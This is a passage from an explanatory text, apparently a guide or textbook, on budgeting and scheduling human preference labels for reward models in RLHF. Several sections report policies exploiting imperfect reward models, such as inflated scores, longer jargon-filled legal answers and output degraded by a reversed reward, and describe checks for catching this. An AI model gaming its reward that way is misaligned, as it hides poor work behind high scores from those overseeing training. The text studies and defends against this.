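More labels help most when they cover situations that the existing ones miss. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For a given total number of examples, more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better. A total of 55,000, for example, can come from 11,000 questions with five solutions each or from 1,375 questions with 40 each. Their labels recorded whether an answer was correct, which a program can check. Human raters have to read every new prompt, so the same number of labels takes them longer when it is spread over more prompts.

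Where judgements come from and how carefully they are made can matter more than how many topics they cover. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums, using 800,000 pairs from each. On one standard test, the model trained on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for specialists, scored 84%, against 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83%, even though the test covered general conversation and safety.

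The same project then scaled up to 15 million pairs. Performance kept improving on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, but showed no trend on tests of subjective preference. One reason may be that the larger training sets made the model more neutral about style, while some of those tests relied on judgments from people and AI models that favored longer or richer answers. If the labels reflect different preferences from those of the intended users, collecting more of the same labels won't fix the mismatch.

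Adding more prompts (the questions the policy is trained on) can even make performance worse. These prompts need no new human labels because the reward model scores the answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an existing million and got no improvement. The policy's performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

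The reward model scored answers to about 90% of the new prompts above a reference answer, which for most tasks was already the best of several attempts. The researchers read a sample and found that many of the high-scoring answers were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model. They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where there was less to exploit. This improved results more than keeping 20% or 50%. Together with a schedule that began with coding and mathematics, the selection raised the overall score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6.

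In this case the reward model was the bottleneck, and training the policy on more prompts gave it more chances to exploit the reward model. Hou and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising throughout training, but most reasoning scores levelled off early. They recommend a large, diverse dataset for the reward model and a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy.

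Two simple checks can show which kind of data to collect next. If accuracy is poor in one category, the team should collect more labels there. If a larger reward model does better on the same labels, the smaller one has not learned everything it could from them.

### Reading a learning curve during collection

As labels arrive, the team can keep extending the learning curve from its pilot, which plots accuracy against the number of labels. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that every doubling of the number of labels takes up the same width. On a linear axis, a curve that gains one point per doubling soon looks flat even though accuracy is still rising.

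Suppose a team has the following results.

| Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 69% |
| 8,000 | 70% |

Doubling the labels again, from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons, will probably add a point at most. At one minute each, the extra comparisons will take 133 hours, which may be worthwhile. At 30 minutes each, they will take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one full-time rater. The following point, if there is one, will take at least twice as much work.

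Noise can easily hide differences this small. If two reward models disagree on one test pair in ten, it takes about 4,000 pairs to show that one is one percentage point more accurate. It is better to judge the trend from all the points on the curve than from the last two.

The order in which labels are collected can distort the curve too. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to design floor plans for apartment buildings. Architects rated, ranked and corrected its designs over several rounds, and the team retrained the model between rounds. To measure how much the feedback helped, the team repeated the training with the first 1,500 examples, then the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000.

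Returns diminished overall but unevenly, with the largest gains at 3,000 and 9,000 examples, especially on the outlines of real buildings. A team that stopped at 7,500 because the curve was rising slowly would have missed one of the largest improvements. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues point out that the later examples also came from better versions of the model, so it is unclear whether the final jump came from more feedback or from feedback on better designs.

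To separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of when they were collected, a team can draw random subsets from all its labels instead of adding them in order of date. It can also compare equal numbers of early and late labels. If the late labels are more useful, a flat curve means that more labels of the old kind no longer help, and a small batch of labels on the latest model's outputs is worth trying before collection ends.

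### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Researchers disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak relationship, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy on human preferences predicted how much people liked the resulting policy better than any other measure it tested. Accuracy in the reward model's weakest areas seemed to be a better predictor than average accuracy, presumably because training pushes the policy toward those areas.

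Part of the disagreement may come from what each test contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, while most public tests contain neither. Liu and colleagues found that raising the score on the most popular public test from about 80 to more than 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer ones. A team should therefore test its reward model on its own prompts and its latest policy's outputs, and check the score for the worst category as well as the average.

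Even then, accuracy only measures whether the reward model is improving. To find out whether the labels are improving the product, the team needs people to judge the policy itself. It can repeat the pilot's policy test, using all the labels for one policy and a random half for the other, without telling raters which is which. The raters and prompts should be different from those that supplied the training labels, or the test will favor the same biases.

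The win rate shows how much the last doubling of labels helped, and the next doubling will usually help less. The team should decide beforehand what win rate would justify the cost of another doubling. If that threshold is 55%, the team needs about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of that size. For reports that take 30 minutes to compare, the test takes 400 hours, a tenth of the 4,000 hours needed to go from 8,000 labels to 16,000. Ziegler and colleagues could have avoided collecting most of their writing-style labels this way.

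If the win rate is still below its target, the team can stop collecting labels when more of the same kind would either not raise it or cost too much, and a small batch of different labels has not helped. If a category where errors have serious consequences still has a high error rate, the team should keep collecting labels for that category and stop for the others.

### When to stop training against the labels

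A team also has to decide how long to train the policy against the labels it has. In principle, Aouad and colleagues' bound gives a divergence budget of log(1 + 2pM), but nobody knows p for a real task. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier and didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, so a team that uses one still has to decide when to stop.

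Overoptimisation can set in after a very small change in the model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with an imperfect automatic reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence was still below 0.01, far under any usual limit. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 points. The answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

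The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while results on an independent test stay flat or fall. Other signs are answers that keep getting longer or more uniform, stock phrases that spread across unrelated prompts, and a reward model that scores nearly every new answer above a strong reference. Somebody has to read the highest-scoring outputs regularly, which is how Shen and colleagues discovered what their scores meant.

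The training loss, which the algorithm minimises, is a poor guide to when to stop a run. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for stopping runs automatically. Stopping when the loss levelled off caught only 38% of the runs that were exploiting their reward and wrongly ended 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 65% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a separate evaluation wrongly ended only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward.

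A team can save copies of the policy throughout training, run an automatic test on each, and ask people to compare a few of the most promising with the starting model. It then keeps the copy that people like best, even if later ones have higher rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that this final check include prompts designed to provoke failures. The team needs a fresh set of comparisons for an unbiased estimate of the chosen copy's quality, because the winner of several close contests is partly lucky.

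## Budgeting human time for long or difficult outputs

When outputs are long, the time each label takes can matter more than the number of labels. Ten thousand comparisons take about 11 hours at four seconds each, 833 hours at five minutes each, and 20,000 hours at two hours each, which is about ten years of full-time work for one person.

A label that takes longer to produce doesn't necessarily contain more information. Whether the outputs are video clips or business plans, a choice between two of them carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

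| What raters compare | Time per comparison | Hours for 10,000 | Most bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 4 seconds | 11 | 900 |
| Pages of text | 5 minutes | 833 | 12 |
| Professional reports | 2 hours | 20,000 | 0.5 |

Real labels carry less than one bit of information because raters make mistakes. Suppose two raters agree 71% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. Each rater is then right about 82% of the time, and a label carries about a third of a bit. If each comparison takes two hours, that is about a sixth of a bit per hour of rater time.

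To get more from an hour, a team can show raters less, or ask them for more once they have read the output.

### How much to show at once

Christiano and colleagues had to choose how long to make the robot video clips that raters compared. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which that proportion held, since raters would have wasted time working out the situation in shorter clips and made fewer comparisons per hour with longer ones.

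Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of an agent. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. But a short clip can leave out what a rater needs to know. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing on their own.

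A team working with text can time its raters on excerpts of several lengths. Raters can judge qualities such as clarity from excerpts, but they cannot tell from a single page whether a report's conclusion follows from its evidence.

### How long experts take and how often they agree

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare pieces of work by AI models and by people. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as raters comparing short Reddit summaries agreed with each other.

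The main results required nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, these comparisons take about a year of full-time work for one model, although experts can save time by ranking several outputs in one sitting.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) used freelance projects that had taken professionals 29 hours on average, but capped each evaluation at 20 or 30 minutes. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept the work, but only 56.9% of the time on comparisons with three possible answers.

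The 94.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The best AI system in the original test passed only 2.5% of the projects, and two people who each approved 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and it is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement can be high even by this stricter measure when a task has a definite outcome. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. They agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.88.

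Reading the full record of an agent's work is slow too. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes per record on one set of tasks and 30 on another that involved code, even though a model had already flagged possible errors. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each record, and the whole project took roughly 800 hours.

### Judging steps instead of whole outputs

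If a rater has already worked through a long answer, marking where it went wrong takes little extra time. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used labels of this kind to train reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote solutions with one step per line, and raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

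A rater who marks the first mistake in a ten-step solution chooses among eleven verdicts, one for each step and one for no mistake. This label can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for "right" or "wrong". Without an answer key, the two labels take about the same time, because the rater has to look for the first mistake anyway to tell whether the solution is correct.

To test the benefit of step labels, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model as a simulated rater. They had it label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole, then trained smaller reward models on each set of labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found little difference in final performance, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's smaller number of step labels.

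The team's first labelling procedure was cumbersome. Raters saw several possible next steps at each point, and wrote their own if all were bad. They often got stuck in long sequences of reasonable steps that made little progress. The team then switched to having raters label whole solutions written in advance, which produced about 95% of the final dataset.

Later projects mostly replaced the human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step counts as good if the attempts often reach the right answer. This works only if a program can check the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a single action by an agent is often not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

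People also find it difficult to identify the step that caused an agent to fail. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students to do this in records that averaged 156 steps. Two students chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. An early error can look harmless until much later, and an agent may just be carrying out a bad instruction from an earlier step.

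Agreement on labels also depends on the type of step. An audit of machine-made labels in *PRO-Step* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the question was whether a thought added anything useful. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues, reports that step-level rewards help less in creative writing than in coding, and that models can earn them with trivial patterns.

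Step labels are most useful when steps are short and raters can explain what makes a step wrong. For long agent runs, a team can have raters correct mistakes as they happen. In *ToolComp* (2025), a person who marked a step as incorrect had to rewrite it before the model continued. Later steps then built on corrected work, so raters didn't have to trace an old error through dozens of actions.

### Splitting a task into parts

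Some outputs are slow to check because the source material is long. A person needs over 12 hours to read a typical novel before judging a summary of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of this reading by dividing the task.

1. Software split each book into passages of about 600 tokens, usually around 200 of them.
2. A model summarised each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
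3. The model joined 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarised the result. It repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, typically after four levels.
4. Raters compared summaries of a single piece at any level, judging them only against the text that the model had been given.

Raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually saw three summaries of the same passage and compared all three pairs, which cut the total time per comparison from about 4 minutes to 1.8. A comparison gives at most 1 bit, so comparing one pair per passage yields at most 15 bits an hour. Ranking three summaries, which have six possible orders, gives up to 2.6 bits per passage and raises the maximum to about 29 bits an hour.

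Labelling a part was over 50 times faster than reading and summarising a book. In the time needed for 100,000 labels on parts, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

Raters gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than human ones and often read like lists of events. One passage of *Pride and Prejudice* mentions someone asking for the heroine's hand. In the context of the chapter, this is an invitation to dance, but the model received only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. The summaries can also miss a slow build-up of resentment, because each sign of it is too small to include in the summary of its passage.

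Splitting a task works best when people can judge each part without knowing the others. Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text when a lower-level summary is confusing. Each label would take longer, but raters could catch errors they otherwise have to treat as facts.

### Scoring written criteria one by one

A rubric, or list of written criteria, divides the judgement into parts without splitting up the output. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with investment bankers to write rubrics for tasks such as building a financial model. Each rubric has about 150 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"), and the score is the weighted percentage of criteria that the work passes.

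A grader who reads the work once can record up to 150 bits this way. The real amount is smaller because many criteria overlap or are easy to predict. A failed criterion also shows what to fix. Two bankers agreed on 84.6% of individual criteria, compared with 71% agreement on whole-output comparisons in *GDPval*. The tasks and questions differ, so the gap doesn't prove that criteria are more reliable.

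Writing a rubric takes expert time before grading starts. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of presentation editing, experts spent about 150 hours on rubrics even though models wrote the first drafts. Each rubric in *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can reproduce research papers, took several weeks, with help from an author of the paper being reproduced. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 basic criteria, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. If every check took 15 minutes, grading one attempt at one paper would take about 104 hours on average.

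A shorter list of criteria is quicker but leaves more out. *APEX-Agents* (2026) averages about four criteria per task and covers only what the task strictly requires. Such a list may be enough when the answer is a single number, but it can't show whether a presentation is persuasive.

Even a long list of criteria can miss problems a client would notice immediately. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects and found that work could meet every criterion but fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to judging each project as a whole. Lau and colleagues likewise report that work scoring above 95% could still be unfit to send to a client.

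### When judgements of parts give the wrong answer about the whole

Small errors matter more when a decision depends on many judgements at once. If a grader is wrong about each criterion with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging k criteria correctly is

P(all correct) = (1 − e)^k

The bankers' 84.6% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 8.4%, if errors are equally likely on every criterion. At that rate, a grader checking work that meets all ten of its critical criteria will pass it on all ten only 42% of the time.

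Average scores are less sensitive to grading errors, but errors still shift them. A grader with the same error rate makes about 13 mistakes on a 150-item rubric. Work that truly meets 95% of equally weighted criteria will score about 87% on average, because most of the mistakes will mark passes as failures. Taking the majority view of several graders on the critical criteria reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when everyone misreads a criterion in the same way.

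Errors also build up when one part feeds into the next. If an important event has a 90% chance of being kept at each level of summarising, it has only a 66% chance of remaining after four levels. Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level. Raters also agreed with each other less when they worked from incoherent summaries, so their labels were least reliable near the top level, where the model most needed improvement.

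The opposite problem arises when a rubric counts one mistake many times. A wrong figure at the start of a financial model can make dozens of later figures wrong, even if every later calculation is sound. *DeepFinance* (2026), whose tasks can take an analyst 20 to 30 hours or more, therefore has separate criteria for the results, how the agent found and used evidence, and its decisions. An agent can earn partial credit for good work after an early error.

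A formula for combining part scores can't reveal a missing criterion, so a team that labels parts should also have people compare a random sample of whole outputs without seeing the part scores. If outputs with high part scores regularly lose these comparisons, the team needs to change the parts or their weights before it collects more labels.

### Asking for feedback, edits and explanations

Raters can also say what is wrong in their own words. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues had one group of people write feedback on AI answers and a separate group revise the answers using that feedback. They trained one model to give feedback and another to make edits. Adding these to an existing 70-billion-parameter model raised its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, to 92.7. That was slightly above DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time.

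A sentence of feedback can point to an error that the reward model would have to infer from a comparison, but it takes longer to write and is harder to check. Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they disliked, often by deleting text. The team had these edits redone and kept the bad versions as examples of what to avoid. The trained editing model often returned the original answer unchanged, perhaps because most human edits kept most of the text.

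Labels that contain more information do not always teach a model faster. Wu and colleagues estimate that a written summary contains up to thousands of bits, but much of that information is in wording choices that could easily have been different. Written examples and comparisons were about equally useful at first. After 10,000 to 20,000 written examples, additional comparisons taught the model far more than additional examples did, and people could make comparisons more than three times as fast. Asking for written work probably makes most sense early on, or when the model keeps making a mistake that people can explain.

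People can explain their feedback in very little time if the interface automates most of the task. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) tested a method called EXPAND on a driving game. People watched replays and rated the agent's actions as good or bad. Software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so raters could explain a rating by removing the outlines of objects that didn't matter. During training, the method blurred everything irrelevant and taught the agent to make the same decision as it would without the blurring.

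In 30 minutes, people gave an average of 2,405 plain ratings or 2,026 ratings with explanations. Adding explanations reduced the number of labels by only 16%, and the agent learned considerably more from the same half-hour. These numbers come from three runs on one game. Both averages exceed one label a second, presumably because each rating applied to all the frames in a 1.8-second window.

The benefit depended on how training used the explanations. Guan and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for attending to the wrong parts of the screen, but the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of five simulated tests. Pointing at objects is much easier than explaining why an argument is weak. A team working with reports could ask raters to highlight the sentence that decided their choice, but it should measure how long this takes and whether it helps before asking for it on every label.

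### Why hiring more people has limits

Extra raters shorten a project only if they can do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the relevant occupation, along with an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They needed graders for each of 44 occupations, and a lawyer with spare time can't help with a backlog of engineering drawings.

Careful checking also takes time from the same small pool of experts. The experts in *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, had at least ten years of experience, and none reviewed their own work. The project needed different people to write the tasks, check the evidence for each criterion, settle disagreements and audit the grading. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one expert graded each of the 210 outputs and a second only reviewed the grade. The review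 catches some mistakes, but measuring how often experts agree requires a second independent grade.

Experts also have other jobs. If 40 of them each give five hours a week, the team gets 200 hours a week, and the 20,000-hour project at the start of this section would take almost two years. Recruiting another 40 would halve that in principle, but the team would first have to find, test and train them, often with help from its current experts.

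It is better to reserve scarce experts for questions that need their knowledge. Trained generalists can check whether files open, totals match and citations exist, and reject work that fails. If this removes half the outputs and cuts expert time on the rest from two hours to 90 minutes each, total expert time falls from 20,000 hours to 7,500. The team should still send experts a random sample of the rejected work, in case the generalists are failing good outputs for superficial reasons.

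## Choosing between collection before training and during it

A team can collect all its labels in parallel before training, and for simple goals this can work as well as collecting them during training. The more training changes what the policy produces, the more it helps to label some of the new outputs. Collecting these labels in a few large batches probably gives most of the benefit.

Training makes the policy's outputs less like the ones raters saw, so the reward model has to predict how people would judge the new ones. If the starting model's reports rarely cite anything, for example, no rater has judged a report with many references. Labels on such reports would correct a bad prediction, but the reports don't exist until training has begun.

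### Offline, batched and online collection

In offline collection, the starting model generates every output, raters label them all, and the team then fits a reward model and trains the policy against it. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines collection as offline when the fitted reward model has no influence on the data. No label depends on another, so enough raters could finish the labeling in an afternoon.

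In batched collection, raters label a batch of outputs, the team refits the reward model and retrains the policy, and the new policy generates the outputs for the next batch.

In online collection, raters keep labelling while the policy trains. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses a strict form in which the policy learns from all earlier labels before generating the responses for the next one, so two raters could never work at the same time. At one minute per label, 60,000 labels would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks around the clock, however many raters the team hired.

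In practice, online systems only loosely synchronize label collection with training. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with raters at any time and fitted the reward model 20 times during a run of two million outputs. They paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. After collecting an initial set, they scheduled 75% of the remaining labels for the first half of the run.

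Christiano and colleagues spread their labels in a similar way. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell steadily, to half its original level after two million time steps. They wanted a good reward model from the start, with labels left for behaviour that appeared later.

| Schedule | Outputs that raters see | What can run side by side | What has to wait |
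|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | All labels | Policy training, until the labels are in |
| Batched | The latest retrained policy's | All labels within a batch | The next batch, until retraining ends |
| Online | The current policy's, or a recent version's | Labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training | Training, when labels fall behind |

### Early comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' agents performed poorly when they learned only from labels gathered at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the goal, and training had maximised that part.

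A simulated rater supplied these labels, so they contained no human error. However, the test put offline collection at an unusual disadvantage because the agents started out acting at random, and clips of random play show little of what a good player does. A language model that has already learned to write produces much more useful outputs to label.

Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting labels before training with collecting them during it, using human raters and a pretrained language model. Each row of the table compares models trained on the same number of labels. People judged the results on 1,024 texts.

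| Task | Labels for each model | Online won | Offline won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive writing | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

For writing style, the schedule made no visible difference. For summaries, people clearly preferred the models trained online, and the researchers noticed that the offline model for Reddit posts often made inaccurate claims. (Their introduction puts the online model's share of the Reddit votes at 71%, but the detailed results give 64%.)

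With 1,024 votes, the margin of error on each percentage is only about 3 points, but variation between training runs adds a larger uncertainty. The news model trained online also scored about 3 points higher on ROUGE, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be "largely noise" because of that variation. Similar caution applies to the human votes, since the 30,000-label Reddit model beat the 60,000-label one by nearly as large a gap.

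Raters also liked copied sentences, so a policy that learned their preferences better was not necessarily better at summarising. The experiment suggests that online collection helped with summaries, but it can't show by how much.

### Why online collection is hard to run

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online labels were necessary for their best summaries, but they planned to stop collecting labels online. Labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could ruin the whole run, and each part was hard to improve separately. The team often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a problem in the reward model, then switch back.

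Quality control was the worst problem with collecting labels during training. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions with known answers to catch careless work. These questions used the starting model's outputs, so as the policy changed and its outputs began to look different, a rater could in principle tell which questions were tests. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the online setting for their failure to notice that raters were rewarding copied text.

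Training can also go wrong for a long time before anyone stops it. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to halt a run.

Online collection also needs raters to work at a steady pace. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors labelled at uneven rates, which could concentrate too many labels on one narrow stretch of behaviour. They attribute one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

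Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting labels in batches as a compromise. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the team can test each part separately. Raters can take days over a batch, which leaves the team time to check their labels before using them. The team can still refit the reward model on all the labels collected so far, because there are few enough human labels that refitting takes little compute.

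### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta used batches on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 models. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered fresh comparisons of the latest models' outputs, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's outputs change.

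The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as Meta hired more raters and the raters became faster. The first five batches contained about 10% of the comparisons, and the last three contained 45%. Most of the responses that raters compared therefore came from fairly advanced versions of the model. If Meta had collected every comparison before training, all the responses would have come from the first version.

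Later labels were harder to make. As the model improved, raters judged more pairs of answers nearly equal and fewer significantly different. The final helpfulness reward model matched raters' choices on 81% of the pairs they found significantly different, but only 55% of the near-ties. The conversations also grew longer, from an average of 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because Meta asked for more complex ones. A team that plans several batches should expect each label in the last ones to take more time and improve the reward model less.

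Retraining in rounds can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Meta trained the third version only on outputs from the version before it, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best outputs from all the earlier versions to the training data.

Meta did not train a comparison model on 1.4 million labels from the first version, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from batching rather than from having more labels. Lambert points out that the need for on-policy labels (labels on outputs of the current policy or one very close to it) "is not well documented", although several leading developers have trained in multiple rounds. In practice, these developers often use "on-policy" loosely for outputs from the same family of models.

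### Fresh outputs without fresh labels

Many later papers report that "online" training beats "offline" training, but these terms often don't refer to when people labelled the data. In "online" training, a policy can generate fresh outputs throughout while a reward model built from old labels scores them. By the definitions used here, that is still offline collection, because people finished labelling before training began.

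The offline method in these comparisons is usually direct preference optimisation (DPO) or something similar. DPO adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model, to make the outputs people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected. It needs no new outputs during training, so it is simple and takes little compute.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested offline and online training with the same comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on them, while the online policy trained on its own new outputs, ranked by a model that had been trained on those comparisons. On four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online policy usually did better at the same divergence from the starting model. Its peak performance was also higher on all four, though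 the difference was smaller for harmlessness and chat. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. A large preference model, rather than people, judged the results.

The result suggests that a team with a finished set of labels should use them to train a reward model, then use that model to train the policy on fresh outputs. It is not evidence that a team should delay its labelling, because both policies were trained on the same labels.

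Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, found that fresh outputs can help even if nobody scores them. They added a step to DPO in which the policy generated new summaries during training. The algorithm used these summaries to measure and limit the policy's drift from the starting model. For a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate as judged by another language model rose from 44% to 50.5%, and drift fell by more than a quarter. Generating the extra summaries took computing time but no human time.

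Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, came closer to testing batched collection. In each of five rounds, a policy generated new summaries, a reward model labelled them, and DPO updated the policy. A second policy was trained on the first round's labels five times over. It stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, while the policy with new labels improved rapidly. But the policy with new labels also had about five times as many, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels.

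A repeat of the test on general conversation started with a model that won 32% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over a fixed set of labels raised the win rate to 41%. Three rounds with new labels raised it to 40%, then 43%, then 45%. Most of this gain came in the first round, when the policy was still learning from the starting model's outputs.

More rounds do not always help. A related method called REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Each round limited how far the policy drifted from the previous round's version, rather than from the original model. Kim and colleagues show that the reward's effect then accumulates over rounds until the policy produces only the highest-scoring answer. A team that trains in rounds should keep measuring divergence from the original model.

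### When labels on the starting model are enough

Offline labels are enough only if they include the kinds of output that a good policy would produce. Researchers call this condition coverage. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source of the labelled outputs produces a particular output y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of the ratio

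π(y) / μ(y)

over all outputs. If the trained policy never makes any output more than 10 times as likely as the source did, C is at most 10. If it produces something that the source never could, C is infinite.

The coefficient limits how much worse the reward model can get as the policy changes:

average squared error on the policy's outputs ≤ C × average squared error on the source's outputs

Both averages add up the same errors with different weights, and no weight grows by more than a factor of C. Suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on outputs like those that raters saw. With C = 100, its typical error on the new policy's outputs could be up to √100 = 10 times as large, or 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, an error of 1 in the difference between two scores can lead to a predicted 73% preference for one of two equally preferred outputs.

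Coverage also determines whether raters see the important outputs. Suppose the best reports have a feature found in one in 10,000 of the starting model's reports, and a good policy would include it half the time. C is then at least 5,000. A set of 60,000 comparisons contains 120,000 reports, of which about 12 would have the feature. If the feature appeared in only one report in a million, there would be an 89% chance that raters never saw it.

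Now suppose the team splits the same 60,000 comparisons into two equal batches. The first contains about six reports with the feature. If training on that batch makes the feature appear in 1% of reports, the second batch contains about 600. Splitting the labels therefore raises the number of useful examples from 12 to about 606. This works only if training on the first batch makes the feature more common, either because six examples are enough or because the reward model generalises from similar reports.

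Song and colleagues proved that methods such as DPO need data that covers every policy they might produce. Their example has three possible outputs, and the starting model produces only the first two. DPO can learn people's preference between those two almost perfectly and still produce a terrible policy, because it can give some probability to the third output, which has no labels and could be terrible.

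Reinforcement learning against a reward model needs less coverage, because the labels have to cover only the policies within the divergence budget. Its KL penalty is computed on the policy's own outputs, so it becomes infinite if the policy can produce an output that the starting model could never produce. The shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the reward model's average squared error and C is the worst coverage coefficient within the budget.

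A small divergence budget doesn't guarantee a small C. If the starting model produces an output once in 100 million times, a new policy could produce it 1% of the time, a million times as often, at a divergence of only about 0.13. The divergence stays small because it is an average, and the other 99% of outputs are nearly as likely as before. A divergence budget makes offline collection safer, but the team still has to inspect the unusual outputs.

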